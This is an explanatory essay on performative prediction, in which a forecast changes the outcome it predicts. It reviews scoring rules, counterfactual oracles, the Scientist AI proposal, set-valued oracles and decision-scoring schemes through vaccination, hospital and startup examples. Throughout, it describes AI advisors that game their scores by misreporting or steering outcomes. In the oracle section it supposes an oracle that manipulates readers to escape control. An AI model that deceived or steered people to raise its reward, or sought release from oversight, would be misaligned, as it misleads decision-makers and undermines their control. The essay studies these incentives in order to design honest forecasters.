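A forecaster can reduce its loss by making the outcome easier to predict, so optimality, which means the lowest possible loss, may not be the better aim.

In the example of the residents who follow the forecast, the authority might grade the advisor with a Brier score for each resident, using the announced uptake as that resident's probability of vaccination. If the advisor announces p and the share who get vaccinated is q, its expected loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², as before. The first term, which is largest when q is 50%, remains even when the forecast is exactly right, because nobody can tell which residents will get vaccinated. The second term is the penalty for error. Because these residents follow the forecast, the advisor can now change both terms, not just the second.

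| Announced | Uptake that follows | Unavoidable loss | Penalty for error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 70% | 0.2100 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 100% | 87.5% | 0.1094 | 0.0156 | 0.1250 |

Only an announcement of 75% matches the probability it produces, but announcing 100% gets a better expected score. Substituting q = 0.375 + 0.5p into the formula gives an expected loss of 0.375 − 0.25p, so the expected score improves as p rises. An advisor that used this result only to maximize its score would announce 100% despite calculating a probability of 87.5%.

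Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to achieve a low loss. *Learning* means fitting the world as it is, and *steering* means moving it to where prediction is easier. In a region where 75% of residents come, a forecast of 100% would have a loss of 0.25 if nobody reacted, compared with 0.1875 for an honest forecast of 75%. Steering lowers the 100% forecast's loss by 0.125, to 0.125, which is below the honest forecast's loss.

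The authority might not mind a lie that raises uptake by 12.5 points, at least until residents stopped believing its forecasts. But the score rewards certainty in either direction. If a district's uptake is 15% plus half of the forecast, the self-consistent answer is 30%. Announcing 30% has an expected loss of 0.21. Announcing 0% reduces the loss to 0.15 but halves uptake to 15%. With feedback this strong, the best-scoring forecast is 100% wherever the self-consistent answer is above 50%, and 0% wherever it is below.

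*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022), an early paper on this problem, showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved much more general results. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reaction functions for which only one answer is self-consistent but another answer scores better. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a wide class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 the best-scoring answer is not self-consistent, unless it lies at the edge of the range, for example at 0% or 100%.

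Weak feedback reduces the problem without removing it. If each extra point in the forecast raised uptake by only 0.1 points, and the self-consistent answer were still 75%, the best-scoring forecast would be about 78%, while actual uptake would be 75.3%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no outcome under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by at most half the strength of the feedback. That is 5 points when the strength is 0.1 and 25 points when it is 0.5.

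A different scoring rule can shrink the error further, but only for yes-or-no questions. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build a rule that brings the error as close to zero as desired, provided there is a cap on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes. The stakes under such rules are very uneven. A human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and only a few cents near one half, and an AI trained on such a rule might predict badly wherever the stakes were small. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random reaction functions, the best-scoring forecasts under the Brier score missed the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, measured as the distance between the two sets of five numbers. These were toy models with linear reactions, so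 they only suggest how large a real advisor's errors might be.

A simpler remedy for vaccination is available, since the authority could score only the gap between the announced share and the share who came, ignoring the unavoidable loss. Announcing 75% would then get a perfect score of zero, and announcing 100% would get a worse one. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules generally fail when forecasts affect outcomes, and they propose a general version of this remedy that grades forecasts on an estimate of the gap. The gap is easy to estimate with 100,000 residents but much harder to estimate for a one-off event such as an outbreak, because a single yes or no gives very little information about the probability.

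Whether an AI has any reason to steer the outcome also depends on how its developers train it. If they retrain it so that each new forecast fits outcomes that have already happened, the announcements in the example approach 75%. If they instead reward it for the scores its announcements later earn, training pushes it towards 100%, even though the scoring rule is the same. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore recommend looking for training methods that hold the outcome fixed while the AI chooses its prediction.

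### Accurate predictions that do harm

Even an honest and accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so the hospital stops treating them and keeps treating the rest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

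Some invented survival rates, for two groups of equal size, show why the hospital might not notice.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 50% | 30% |

Hospitals often judge a model by its *discrimination*, meaning how well it separates patients who survive from patients who die. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In the table, this rises from 0.60 to 0.70 after the change, so the model seems to have improved even though one in five patients with fast-growing tumours has died because of how the hospital used it.

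A calibration check would reveal a change, because the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 30% survived. But if the hospital responded by retraining the model, the new model would predict 30%, the hospital would continue to withhold treatment, and 30% would survive. The prediction would now be accurate and stable, but the records would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours to show how many would survive with treatment.

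Staying well calibrated after deployment isn't a sign of success either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simplified setting in which the old policy treats everyone or no one, and the new one depends on a single yes-or-no fact about the patient. They prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model should therefore become less well calibrated. Kim and Perdomo make a similar point about US schools that predict which pupils may fail to graduate. If a school gives those pupils extra help and they graduate, the predictions look wrong because the help worked.

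An authority could make the hospital's mistake by closing the clinics with the lowest forecast uptake. Uptake nearby would then be low, as predicted, even if those clinics had been doing more good than any others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a prediction model helps by giving it to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing how their patients fare with how other clinicians' patients do.

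## Answers given as if unread, and answers that stay true once read

An advisor can gain from steering residents only if its grade depends on a forecast that residents have seen. One remedy is to grade it only on forecasts that nobody saw. In the running example, uptake is 65% when the authority publishes no forecast, and 75% is the only published figure that comes true. An advisor graded on hidden forecasts would learn to answer 65%. Some researchers instead want answers that stay true after publication, and they have to decide what an advisor should do when several answers would stay true.

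### Grading only the hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design they call the *counterfactual oracle*, an oracle being an AI that does nothing but answer questions. They assumed the worst about it: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape human control, and could find an answer that would lead people to release it. Usually people read the answer, but only after they have shut the system down with a reward of zero. Occasionally, at random, nobody reads it. An automatic system then stores the answer, waits for the real outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule. The reward is

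reward = I × score

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever there are readers. In the hidden cases the answer can't affect the outcome, so the proper scoring rule works as intended. The draw takes place after the system has answered, so it has to treat every question as one that might count.

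Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company earned a fixed profit of between 0 and 25. If investors and customers saw it, the company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, it learned to answer 6, and publishing that answer raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

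Hiding some answers also determines whether a system learns to predict what happens once people have read its answer or what would have happened if they hadn't. Ordinary training leaves this open. Rubi and Johannes, in a post about the safety of oracles, point out that historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's own prediction affected the outcome. Both kinds of prediction therefore fit the data equally well. An authority that bought an advisor trained on old vaccination records couldn't tell from its past accuracy whether it would answer 65% or 75%.

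### The limits of hiding

Some answers matter only because somebody acts on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors test the treatment in the cases where nobody reads the prediction. Likewise, if the authority pays residents only when a forecast persuades it to, it will never pay when the forecast is hidden, so the advisor will never be graded on predicting a payment's effect. To avoid this, the authority would have to pay in some of the cases where the forecast is hidden.

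An authority also can't use the forecasts it hides when it plans. If it runs two campaigns a year and hides one forecast in 20, it would grade the advisor about once every ten years. Hiding half the forecasts would give it one grade a year, but it would have to plan half its campaigns without a forecast.

Officials who can't see a forecast may ask again in different words. Rubi and Johannes warn that the advisor's second answer could then influence the outcome used to grade its first answer. Asking a different advisor causes the same problem, and Armstrong and O'Rourke say nobody should do this after hiding an answer.

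That rule is hard to keep when other organisations also have advisors. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will read its own answer, but it knows that people will read the other's. Suppose that the authority and a newspaper each have such an advisor, and that when one forecast is hidden, residents react to the other exactly as before. If the newspaper publishes 65%, the authority's advisor should predict 70%. If the authority publishes that, the newspaper's advisor should predict 72.5%. The forecasts agree only when both reach 75%, so the advisors arrive at the self-consistent answer even though neither was ever rewarded for influencing anyone. This is harmless when only one such answer exists, but when there are several, the advisors could settle on any of them. A reader commenting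 on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* noted that the problem arises unless the owners coordinate their random draws to hide all the oracles' answers at once.

Asking an advisor to imagine a world without itself doesn't help much, because people in that world would still want a forecast and might build another advisor. Rubi and Johannes think that only a world in which nobody can build such advisors would avoid the problem completely, and they don't know how to train a system to predict that world. They suggest having the advisor imagine that it has been replaced by a simple substitute that gives fixed probabilities. If the substitute always announced 70%, the advisor would answer 72.5%. This answer is definite and describes a world close to the real one, but it is still wrong once the authority publishes it.

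Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that their design is safe and useful. The post on random selection calls that conclusion "wrong or misleading". Training rewards a system for accuracy in the hidden cases, but the resulting system may pursue some other goal that happened to produce the same answers. It might also predict that someone hostile will seize control of the grading, and so give answers meant to please that person.

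### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to remove the incentive to steer without hiding any answers. Their design, Scientist AI, has a predictor and a separate layer of code, the *scaffold*, which decides what to release. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Its developers may not reward, penalise, rank or select versions of it according to the real or predicted effects of releasing its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and, less obviously, choosing between saved versions of the model by how accurate their published forecasts turned out to be. Bengio and colleagues call such training *consequence-invariant*.

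The records separate facts from claims. If an official wrote that payments raise uptake, the recorded fact is that the official wrote this, and the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. The aim is to train a system that explains what people say instead of imitating them.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats a published answer as an intervention, so when it supposes that the authority publishes 70%, it changes its forecast of later uptake but not its estimates of anything that has already happened. The scaffold then looks for a figure that would be accurate once published, such as 75% for the authority. If there are several, it chooses by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can release the figure that would have the smallest error. For the board that pays only when the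 forecast is below 62%, that figure is 62%, which would be two points too high.

The scaffold can also refuse to answer. It compares the chance of a specified harm if it releases the answer with the chance if it doesn't, and refuses if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* (the logarithm of the odds) of that harm by a set amount or more. If publishing a forecast would raise the chance of a dangerous crush at a clinic from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, and a scaffold with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the forecast.

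Developers may add the results of published forecasts to the records for a later version of the predictor, as ordinary observations. They may also run small experiments in which forecasts affect outcomes. Without such evidence, the predictor would have little data on how residents react to its published forecasts.

### What the safety theorem covers

Training that never rewards harm might still produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with the scaffold's checks, using it raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. They prove that at every stage of training

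chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Those figures are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones directly.

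The proof takes a few lines of algebra once one assumes that C has a limit, so the argument depends on whether R and C are both small. The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each. The theorem does not assume that these 10,000 mistakes are independent. If they were, and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all of them happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, but mistakes in a neural network are unlikely to be independent because one mistaken belief can produce thousands of wrong approvals. The case for a small C is that nothing in the training points towards harm. Researchers could refute either claim by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that they are rare.

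The argument also requires that an ideal predictor, one that drew exactly the right conclusions from its records, would be safe with the same checks in place. Developers have to verify this for each use, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one. Parts of the design are still only requirements. For instance, Bengio and colleagues describe what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but give no finished algorithm for it.

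They leave out deliberate misuse, attacks through malicious questions, agents built on top of the predictor, and interaction between several predictors, which causes problems for counterfactual oracles. They also leave out harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. That last exclusion matters most to the health authority. If the advisor forecasts 75% and only 60% of residents come, it has made a harmful error, but probably not a dangerous one in the theorem's sense. The paper argues for accuracy separately, with claims about what happens as data and computing power grow without limit.

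### The world the reader is in

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. Anyone reading the answer knows it has been read, so if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a situation they are not in. An authority that publishes 65% will see 70% of residents come, even if the advisor did its work well.

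The objection is right about accuracy, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment shows the error. But they designed the hidden cases to remove a reason to manipulate people, and the cases do that even when the answers are wrong once people read them. An advisor rewarded only when nobody reads its answer gains nothing by announcing 100% to draw a crowd. An answer given as if unread is also accurate if it stays in the director's office and doesn't change what the authority does.

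The error can also affect comparisons between plans. Suppose that without the payment, uptake is 60% if the authority publishes no forecast, and that each extra point in a published forecast again raises uptake by half a point. The self-consistent forecast is then 65% without the payment and 75% with it. The gain from paying is five points according to the unread answers, but ten if the authority publishes a correct forecast either way. Half of the ten-point gain comes from residents responding to the higher forecast. The unread answers still rank the plans correctly here, but they could make a worthwhile payment look too expensive.

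### When several answers would come true

Asking for an answer that stays true once read creates a different problem, because more than one answer may qualify. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will see the answer too, and it will affect how much money she raises and how hard everyone works. If the advisor announces 10%, 80% or 90%, the chance of success becomes the number announced. But 80% is unstable. A forecast slightly above 80% produces a chance slightly higher than the forecast, so an advisor that kept revising its forecast to match would climb to 90%. If it started slightly below 80%, it would fall to 10%.

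Heitzig argues that an advisor that picks one of these numbers makes a decision about the founder's company on grounds that her question didn't supply. Accuracy can't settle the choice, because the expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 whether the advisor announces 10% or 90%. An advisor that cared only about its score would therefore be indifferent between a company that almost certainly fails and one that almost certainly succeeds, and any slight leaning could decide the matter. The Scientist AI scaffold would apply a written rule, but somebody has to write that rule. "Choose the least harmful" doesn't clearly favor either number, because the founder would prefer 90% and a rival competing for the same investors would not.

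Heitzig worries that hidden goals could develop in this gap, and cites 2020 work by Krueger and colleagues in connection with one of them, a preference for worlds that are easier to predict. An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how a system could develop this preference. A marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any forecast within those limits is therefore correct. But a forecast of 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while forecasts of 25% and 75% have a better score of 0.1875. An advisor trained to improve its score on published forecasts would learn to announce 25% or 75%, and the marker would then tend to move in one direction only because uneven odds make its moves easier to predict.

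Developers can encourage this drift without meaning to. A commenter on the post about random selection imagined a training method that scrambles a model's parameters whenever the model fails at its task and otherwise leaves them alone. After enough rounds, the surviving model is likely to be one whose behaviour helps it succeed in later rounds too. The commenter later accepted that the argument doesn't apply to the usual way of training neural networks, which adjusts them a little after each error, but thought it still held for methods that keep only the best performers. A health authority would be using such a method if it tried ten advisors and each year kept those whose published forecasts had been most accurate.

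Consequence-invariant training forbids that kind of selection. Bengio and colleagues also express the idea mathematically, as a symmetry between futures. If the predictor's starting assumptions treat two futures as equally likely, then swapping them throughout a question must leave the answer unchanged. With the marker, left and right are interchangeable at the start. A predictor with this symmetry couldn't guide the marker to +10 from everywhere, because any pull towards +10 on one side of zero would need an equal pull towards −10 on the other. But the symmetry alone would still allow it to guide the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image, or to push the marker away from zero on both sides, which makes the marker's movements more predictable. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has, which the paper leaves open.

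### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig would rather not leave the choice to the advisor. The advisor would report a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and a rule fixed in advance would determine the set.

In the startup case, the advisor can't settle on an answer by looking for the smallest set that will contain the outcome once the set is announced. The set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet that condition and are the same size, so the advisor would still have to choose between them. The range from 0% to 100% always meets it too, but the founder learns nothing from it.

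Heitzig's rule is stricter because readers may narrow an answer down. Someone told "between 10% and 40%" might settle on 20% and act as though the advisor had said so. The set therefore has to remain right whichever part of it readers adopt, and it should contain nothing that no such reading would bring about. If C is the set and f(C′) is the probability that follows when readers adopt the part C′, the condition is

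C = {f(C′) : C′ is any part of C}

The parts include the empty one, which stands for getting no answer. Including it makes a smallest set possible, because every acceptable set must then contain the outcome that follows when the advisor declines to answer. {10%} therefore qualifies only if 10% is also the outcome without an answer, and the same is true of {90%}.

To find the set, the advisor starts with the outcome that would occur if it gave no answer. It adds the outcome that would follow if readers adopted that number, then the outcomes for every combination of the numbers collected so far, and continues until nothing new appears. Enlarging the set can only add possible readings, so a theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski guarantees that the process has a smallest stable result. Unlike the existence argument from 1954, the theorem does not require the reaction to be continuous,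 though without continuity the steps may have to go on beyond any ordinary infinite sequence. If publication has no effect on the outcome, the set contains only the usual single number.

### From 65% to 75%

The resulting set can have gaps, so Heitzig also considers a version that allows only intervals. Under two conditions, the smallest acceptable interval runs from the outcome with no answer to the self-consistent answer that an advisor would reach by starting from that outcome and repeatedly revising its forecast. The first condition is that the outcome responds smoothly to a published number and never falls when the number rises. The second is that announcing a range never produces an outcome outside those that the individual numbers in it would produce.

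For the authority, those ends are 65% and 75%. Uptake rises by half a point for each point the forecast rises, which meets the first condition. The example doesn't cover how residents react to a range, so suppose they settle on some number within it.

| How residents take "65% to 75%" | Uptake that follows |
|---|---|
| They get no answer | 65% |
| They settle on 65% | 70% |
| They settle on 70% | 72.5% |
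| They settle on 75% | 75% |

Every result lies within the interval, and no shorter interval would work. It has to include 65%, the result when no answer is given. Including 65% requires including 70%, which requires including 72.5%, and so on up to 75%.

This makes the authority's forecast less precise. With 100,000 residents, a clinic manager would have to prepare for anything from 65,000 to 75,000 visits, even though announcing 75% would have been exactly right. The lower half of the interval is especially wasteful, because uptake is always at least 70% once residents have read and used the forecast. The interval includes the figures between 65% and 70% only because it can't have a gap.

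Plans also become harder to compare. By the same method, the interval without the payment is 60% to 65%. From the two intervals alone, someone could conclude that paying adds anywhere from 0 to 15 points, whereas the gain under the self-consistent forecasts is 10. This example had only one self-consistent answer, so the advisor had no choice to abuse, and the authority gained nothing by giving up precision.

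The conditions also matter. Suppose 65% of the complacent residents, for whom only a forecast of 60% comes true, would come without a forecast. A range of 60% to 65% isn't safe to announce, because if residents expected 65%, uptake would fall to 57.5%, below the range. If ranges still cause no overshoot, the smallest range that works is 57.5% to 65%.

The startup breaks the other condition. Heitzig supposes that uncertainty unsettles the founder and pulls her chance of success towards 40%, which is also her chance if she gets no answer. The smallest set then covers everything from 10% to about 26%, plus separate points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because repeated revision from 40% leads down to 10%. So the founder would never learn that a forecast of 90% would have come true. Heitzig also offers a larger set that includes every self-consistent number, but here it runs from 10% to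 90%, which is too wide to help an investor much. People still have to choose between the two rules, but they can do so openly before anyone asks a question.

The smaller set also depends heavily on the outcome without an answer. If both conditions held and the founder's chance without an answer were 79%, the interval would be 10% to 79%. At 81%, it would be 81% to 90%. An advisor that misjudged this figure by two points, by accident or otherwise, could reverse the message. As a safeguard, Heitzig proposes training the part that estimates reactions only for accuracy and having a separate search find the set, so that training never rewards the estimates for the set they lead to. But each time the advisor answers, its developers observe the reaction to only one announcement, and Heitzig leaves open how they should estimate the reactions to all the others.

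## Getting honest answers about the plans not chosen

Heitzig's intervals make a forecast safe to publish by making it less precise. When a forecast affects the outcome mainly through the board's choice of plan, the advisor can stay precise by giving one prediction for each plan. No single figure stays correct for the board with the 62% cut-off. The answer "65% if you pay, 60% if you don't" does, because it can change which plan the board picks but not what either plan would achieve.

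Such an answer is a *conditional forecast*, a set of predictions, one for each action the decision-maker might take. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which projects global temperatures for each of several air pollution scenarios. A projection of severe warming under heavy pollution can still be correct even if governments respond to it by polluting less.

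### When one prediction per plan is enough

This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. Write F for the forecast, A for the action and Y for the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call the outcome *forecast-invariant*, given the action, if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

In other words, once the action is settled, a different forecast would not have changed the outcome. They also prove that someone who knows only the causal diagram needs this condition. If the diagram connects the forecast to the outcome in any way other than through the action, some situation that fits the diagram has no correct conditional forecast.

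The condition fails if residents read the forecast. Suppose, as before, that each extra point in a published forecast raises uptake by half a point. If the authority publishes "65% if we pay, 60% if we don't" and then pays, 70% of residents come. The authority could keep the forecast confidential, or the advisor could treat publication as part of the plan and say "72.5% if you pay and publish a forecast of 70%."

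It can also fail when the board knows something that the advisor doesn't. In the slump example, paying brings uptake to 55% in a slump and 75% in a normal season, and the two are equally likely. If an optimistic forecast leads the board to pay in every season, uptake when it pays averages 65%. If a less optimistic forecast leads it to pay only in slumps, the average is 55%. The correct "if you pay" figure then depends on the forecast, because the forecast partly determines how much decision selection bias there is.

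Forecasters can also influence what happens when a plan leaves details open. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a professor who asks for a forecast of lunch at each nearby restaurant without saying what she would order. The forecaster could, for instance, predict that she won't enjoy her meal, leading her to order something cheap. Similarly, a forecast for "pay 200 kronor" could affect whether the finance office chooses cash or a tax credit.

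Even when the condition holds, a conditional forecast can be right about one plan and wrong about another. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every action the decision-maker might take after hearing it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about every action the decision-maker will certainly not take after hearing it. Suppose 65% of residents would come if the authority paid, but the advisor says "55% if you pay, 60% if you don't". The board picks the plan with the higher figure, so it doesn't pay, and 60% come. The forecast was observationally correct but not counterfactually correct. Uptake was five points lower than it would have been with payment, and nothing in the records shows this.

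### Only the chosen plan receives a grade

An advisor can gain from such a mistake. In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described an example that fits the authority's situation. Suppose the board wants uptake to pass 75% and will choose whichever of two plans has the better forecast. Paying residents has a 50% chance of reaching that goal, and a persuasion campaign has a 25% chance.

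The board grades the advisor with the *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to what happened. The score is never above zero, and higher is better. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule.

If the advisor is honest, the board pays, and the advisor's expected score is

0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.693

If the advisor instead gives paying a 20% chance and is honest about persuasion, the board chooses persuasion. The advisor's expected score is then

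0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562

The lie improves the advisor's score because the persuasion campaign usually fails, which makes its outcome easier to predict. The lie also halves the authority's chance of success. Nobody catches the advisor, because the board never finds out what paying would have done.

Hudson (2025), in the published version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, illustrates this with a hypothetical intensive-care unit. For one type of patient, the risk of death is 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. An honest conditional forecast leads the unit to give extra care and has an expected Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, where lower is better. A dishonest forecast of 90% with ordinary care and 95% with extra care makes extra care look useless, so the unit withholds it. The forecaster's expected score then improves to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

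Othman and Sandholm considered a decision-maker who consults a single expert and always takes the action with the best forecast. They proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule, meaning one that treats good and bad outcomes alike, can guarantee both that the expert does best by being honest and that the decision-maker gets the best action.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, explain why untried actions are an obstacle. If two experts agree about persuasion but disagree about paying, and the board will certainly choose persuasion, any given report earns both experts the same expected score. The same report is therefore best for both, even though it can't match both experts' beliefs about paying.

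Hanson's decision markets have the same weakness, because they refund bets on the options not chosen. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind power, where the market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market rewards traders for improving its forecast of the option the company chooses. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse option, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. Unlike decision selection bias, this happens even if the company has no private information.

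With other ways of deciding, the advisor may even gain by misreporting the chances of the plan the board carries out. Suppose, with invented figures, that a board will run a new pilot scheme if the advisor gives it at least a 15% chance of success, and will otherwise repeat last year's campaign, which has a 50% chance. The pilot's true chance is 10%. An honest forecast leads to the repeat campaign and an expected Brier score of 0.25. Announcing 15% leads to the pilot and a much better score of 0.0925, although the forecast is five percentage points too high. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules in general fail on problems like this, even when the forecast affects outcomes only through the action.

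### Choosing partly at random

Chen and colleagues create an incentive for honesty by giving every plan some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker draws a plan at random, usually favouring the one with the best forecast, and divides the expert's score by the drawn plan's probability of being chosen.

Suppose the board chooses the plan with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. The table shows the advisor's expected log score.

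| Advisor's report | Board always follows the forecast | Random choice, ordinary score | Random choice, divided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 50% for paying, 25% for persuasion | −0.693 | −0.680 | −1.255 |
| Dishonest: 20% for paying, 25% for persuasion | −0.562 | −0.598 | −1.479 |

Random choice alone doesn't make honesty the advisor's best strategy here, because by lying it can still steer the board towards the easier plan 90% of the time. Dividing each score by the plan's chance of selection removes that advantage. If a plan has a 10% chance of selection, the board scores its forecast a tenth as often, but the score counts ten times as much. The advisor therefore expects the same total as if the board had tried both plans and graded both forecasts.

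Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. To prevent this, the assistant has to give every question some chance of being marked and divide its mark by that chance.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* gives a version for traders. If a plan had a 10% chance of selection and is chosen, a contract that would normally pay $1 if the plan succeeds pays $10 instead. Contracts on plans that aren't chosen pay nothing, and traders don't get their money back. According to the paper, traders needn't know the probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that every plan has some chance.

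To get honest answers this way, the decision-maker must sometimes carry out a plan it expects to be worse. In the example, this lowers the chance of success from 50% to 47.5%. If the board took the worse plan only 1% of the time, the chance of success would fall by just a quarter of a percentage point, but the board would have to multiply the score for that plan by 100. If persuasion then went ahead and succeeded against a 25% forecast, the advisor's score would be about −139. Rewards that vary this much make learning harder, and Hudson notes that an AI would need ever more training data as the probabilities shrank. A board also can't credibly promise to carry out a disastrous plan if the draw selects it.

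*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids random choice by grading forecasts against something other than the final outcome. For example, the authority might have a confidential survey about one of the plans. The advisors predict what the survey found, and the authority grades them on it whichever plan it chooses. The survey has to help predict the plan's success, and the authority has to know or learn how closely the survey's results are related to that success. In simulations where each such signal was right two-thirds of the time, learners trained this way performed about as well as a statistical model that had all their information.

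### Paying for results

Another approach is to give the advisor a stake in the decision-maker's success. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, the advisor recommends an action, the decision-maker takes it, and the advisor receives a share of the resulting *utility*, a number measuring how good the result is for the decision-maker. If the authority gives an advisor a bonus of 1,000 kronor whenever uptake passes 75%, the advisor earns 500 kronor on average by recommending the payment and 250 by recommending persuasion, so it earns more by recommending the plan the authority would prefer.

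The authority can also learn how likely the advisor thinks the plan is to succeed. Suppose the authority offers the advisor 1,000 shares that each pay 1 krona if the plan succeeds, at prices that rise evenly from 0 to 1 krona. An advisor that thinks the chance is 50% buys 500 shares, because it expects the rest to pay less than they cost. Its expected profit is 125 kronor. If the plan were persuasion, which the advisor gives a 25% chance, it would buy 250 shares and expect to make about 31 kronor, so recommending the better plan is still more profitable.

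Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scheme that always encourages the best recommendation can give the expert a positive reason to be honest about the recommended action's expected utility, but not about other details of what will happen. Rewarding the expert for getting those details right would encourage them to recommend predictable actions. For example, under one version of the Brier score where higher is better, an expert would earn 1 for recommending an action that was certain to lead to a particular bad result, but only 0.25 for recommending the best action if it had four equally likely results. So if the authority cared only about uptake, it couldn't use this method to get a reliable forecast of queues at the clinics.

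Boeken and colleagues found a way around this limit when the plans aren't close in value. Suppose utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the two plans are worth 0.5 and 0.25. If the authority knows that the best plan is always at least 0.2 better than any other, it can add an accuracy bonus of up to 0.2. An advisor that recommended a worse plan would lose more than the bonus could make up, so it has reason to recommend the best plan and forecast its results accurately. This requires the authority to know the minimum size of the gap without knowing which plan is better.

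The authority has to measure whatever it rewards. It doesn't need a complete formula for its values in advance, because it can judge the one result that occurs. But Hudson points out that this can fail if the result changes the decision-maker's values or how honestly it can report them. The advisor is also no longer neutral about the outcome. For example, if residents follow published forecasts, an advisor rewarded for high uptake gains by exaggerating.

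An advisor may also have a stake in which plan is chosen. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if the local forecaster predicts rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, which creates an incentive to exaggerate the chance of rain. If the mayor knows that renting the hall is worth $100 to the forecaster, she can remove that incentive by paying $100 extra whenever she chooses the park, on top of an ordinary accuracy score. If she knows the forecaster's interest only roughly, she can't guarantee honesty, but Boutilier shows how to limit the size of the lie.

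### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and rewards each for doing better than the other:

reward = own score − rival's score

With more than two predictors, each one's reward is its own score minus the average of the others' scores. If a predictor persuades the board to take a plan that is easier to predict, everyone's score improves, so the advantage cancels out.

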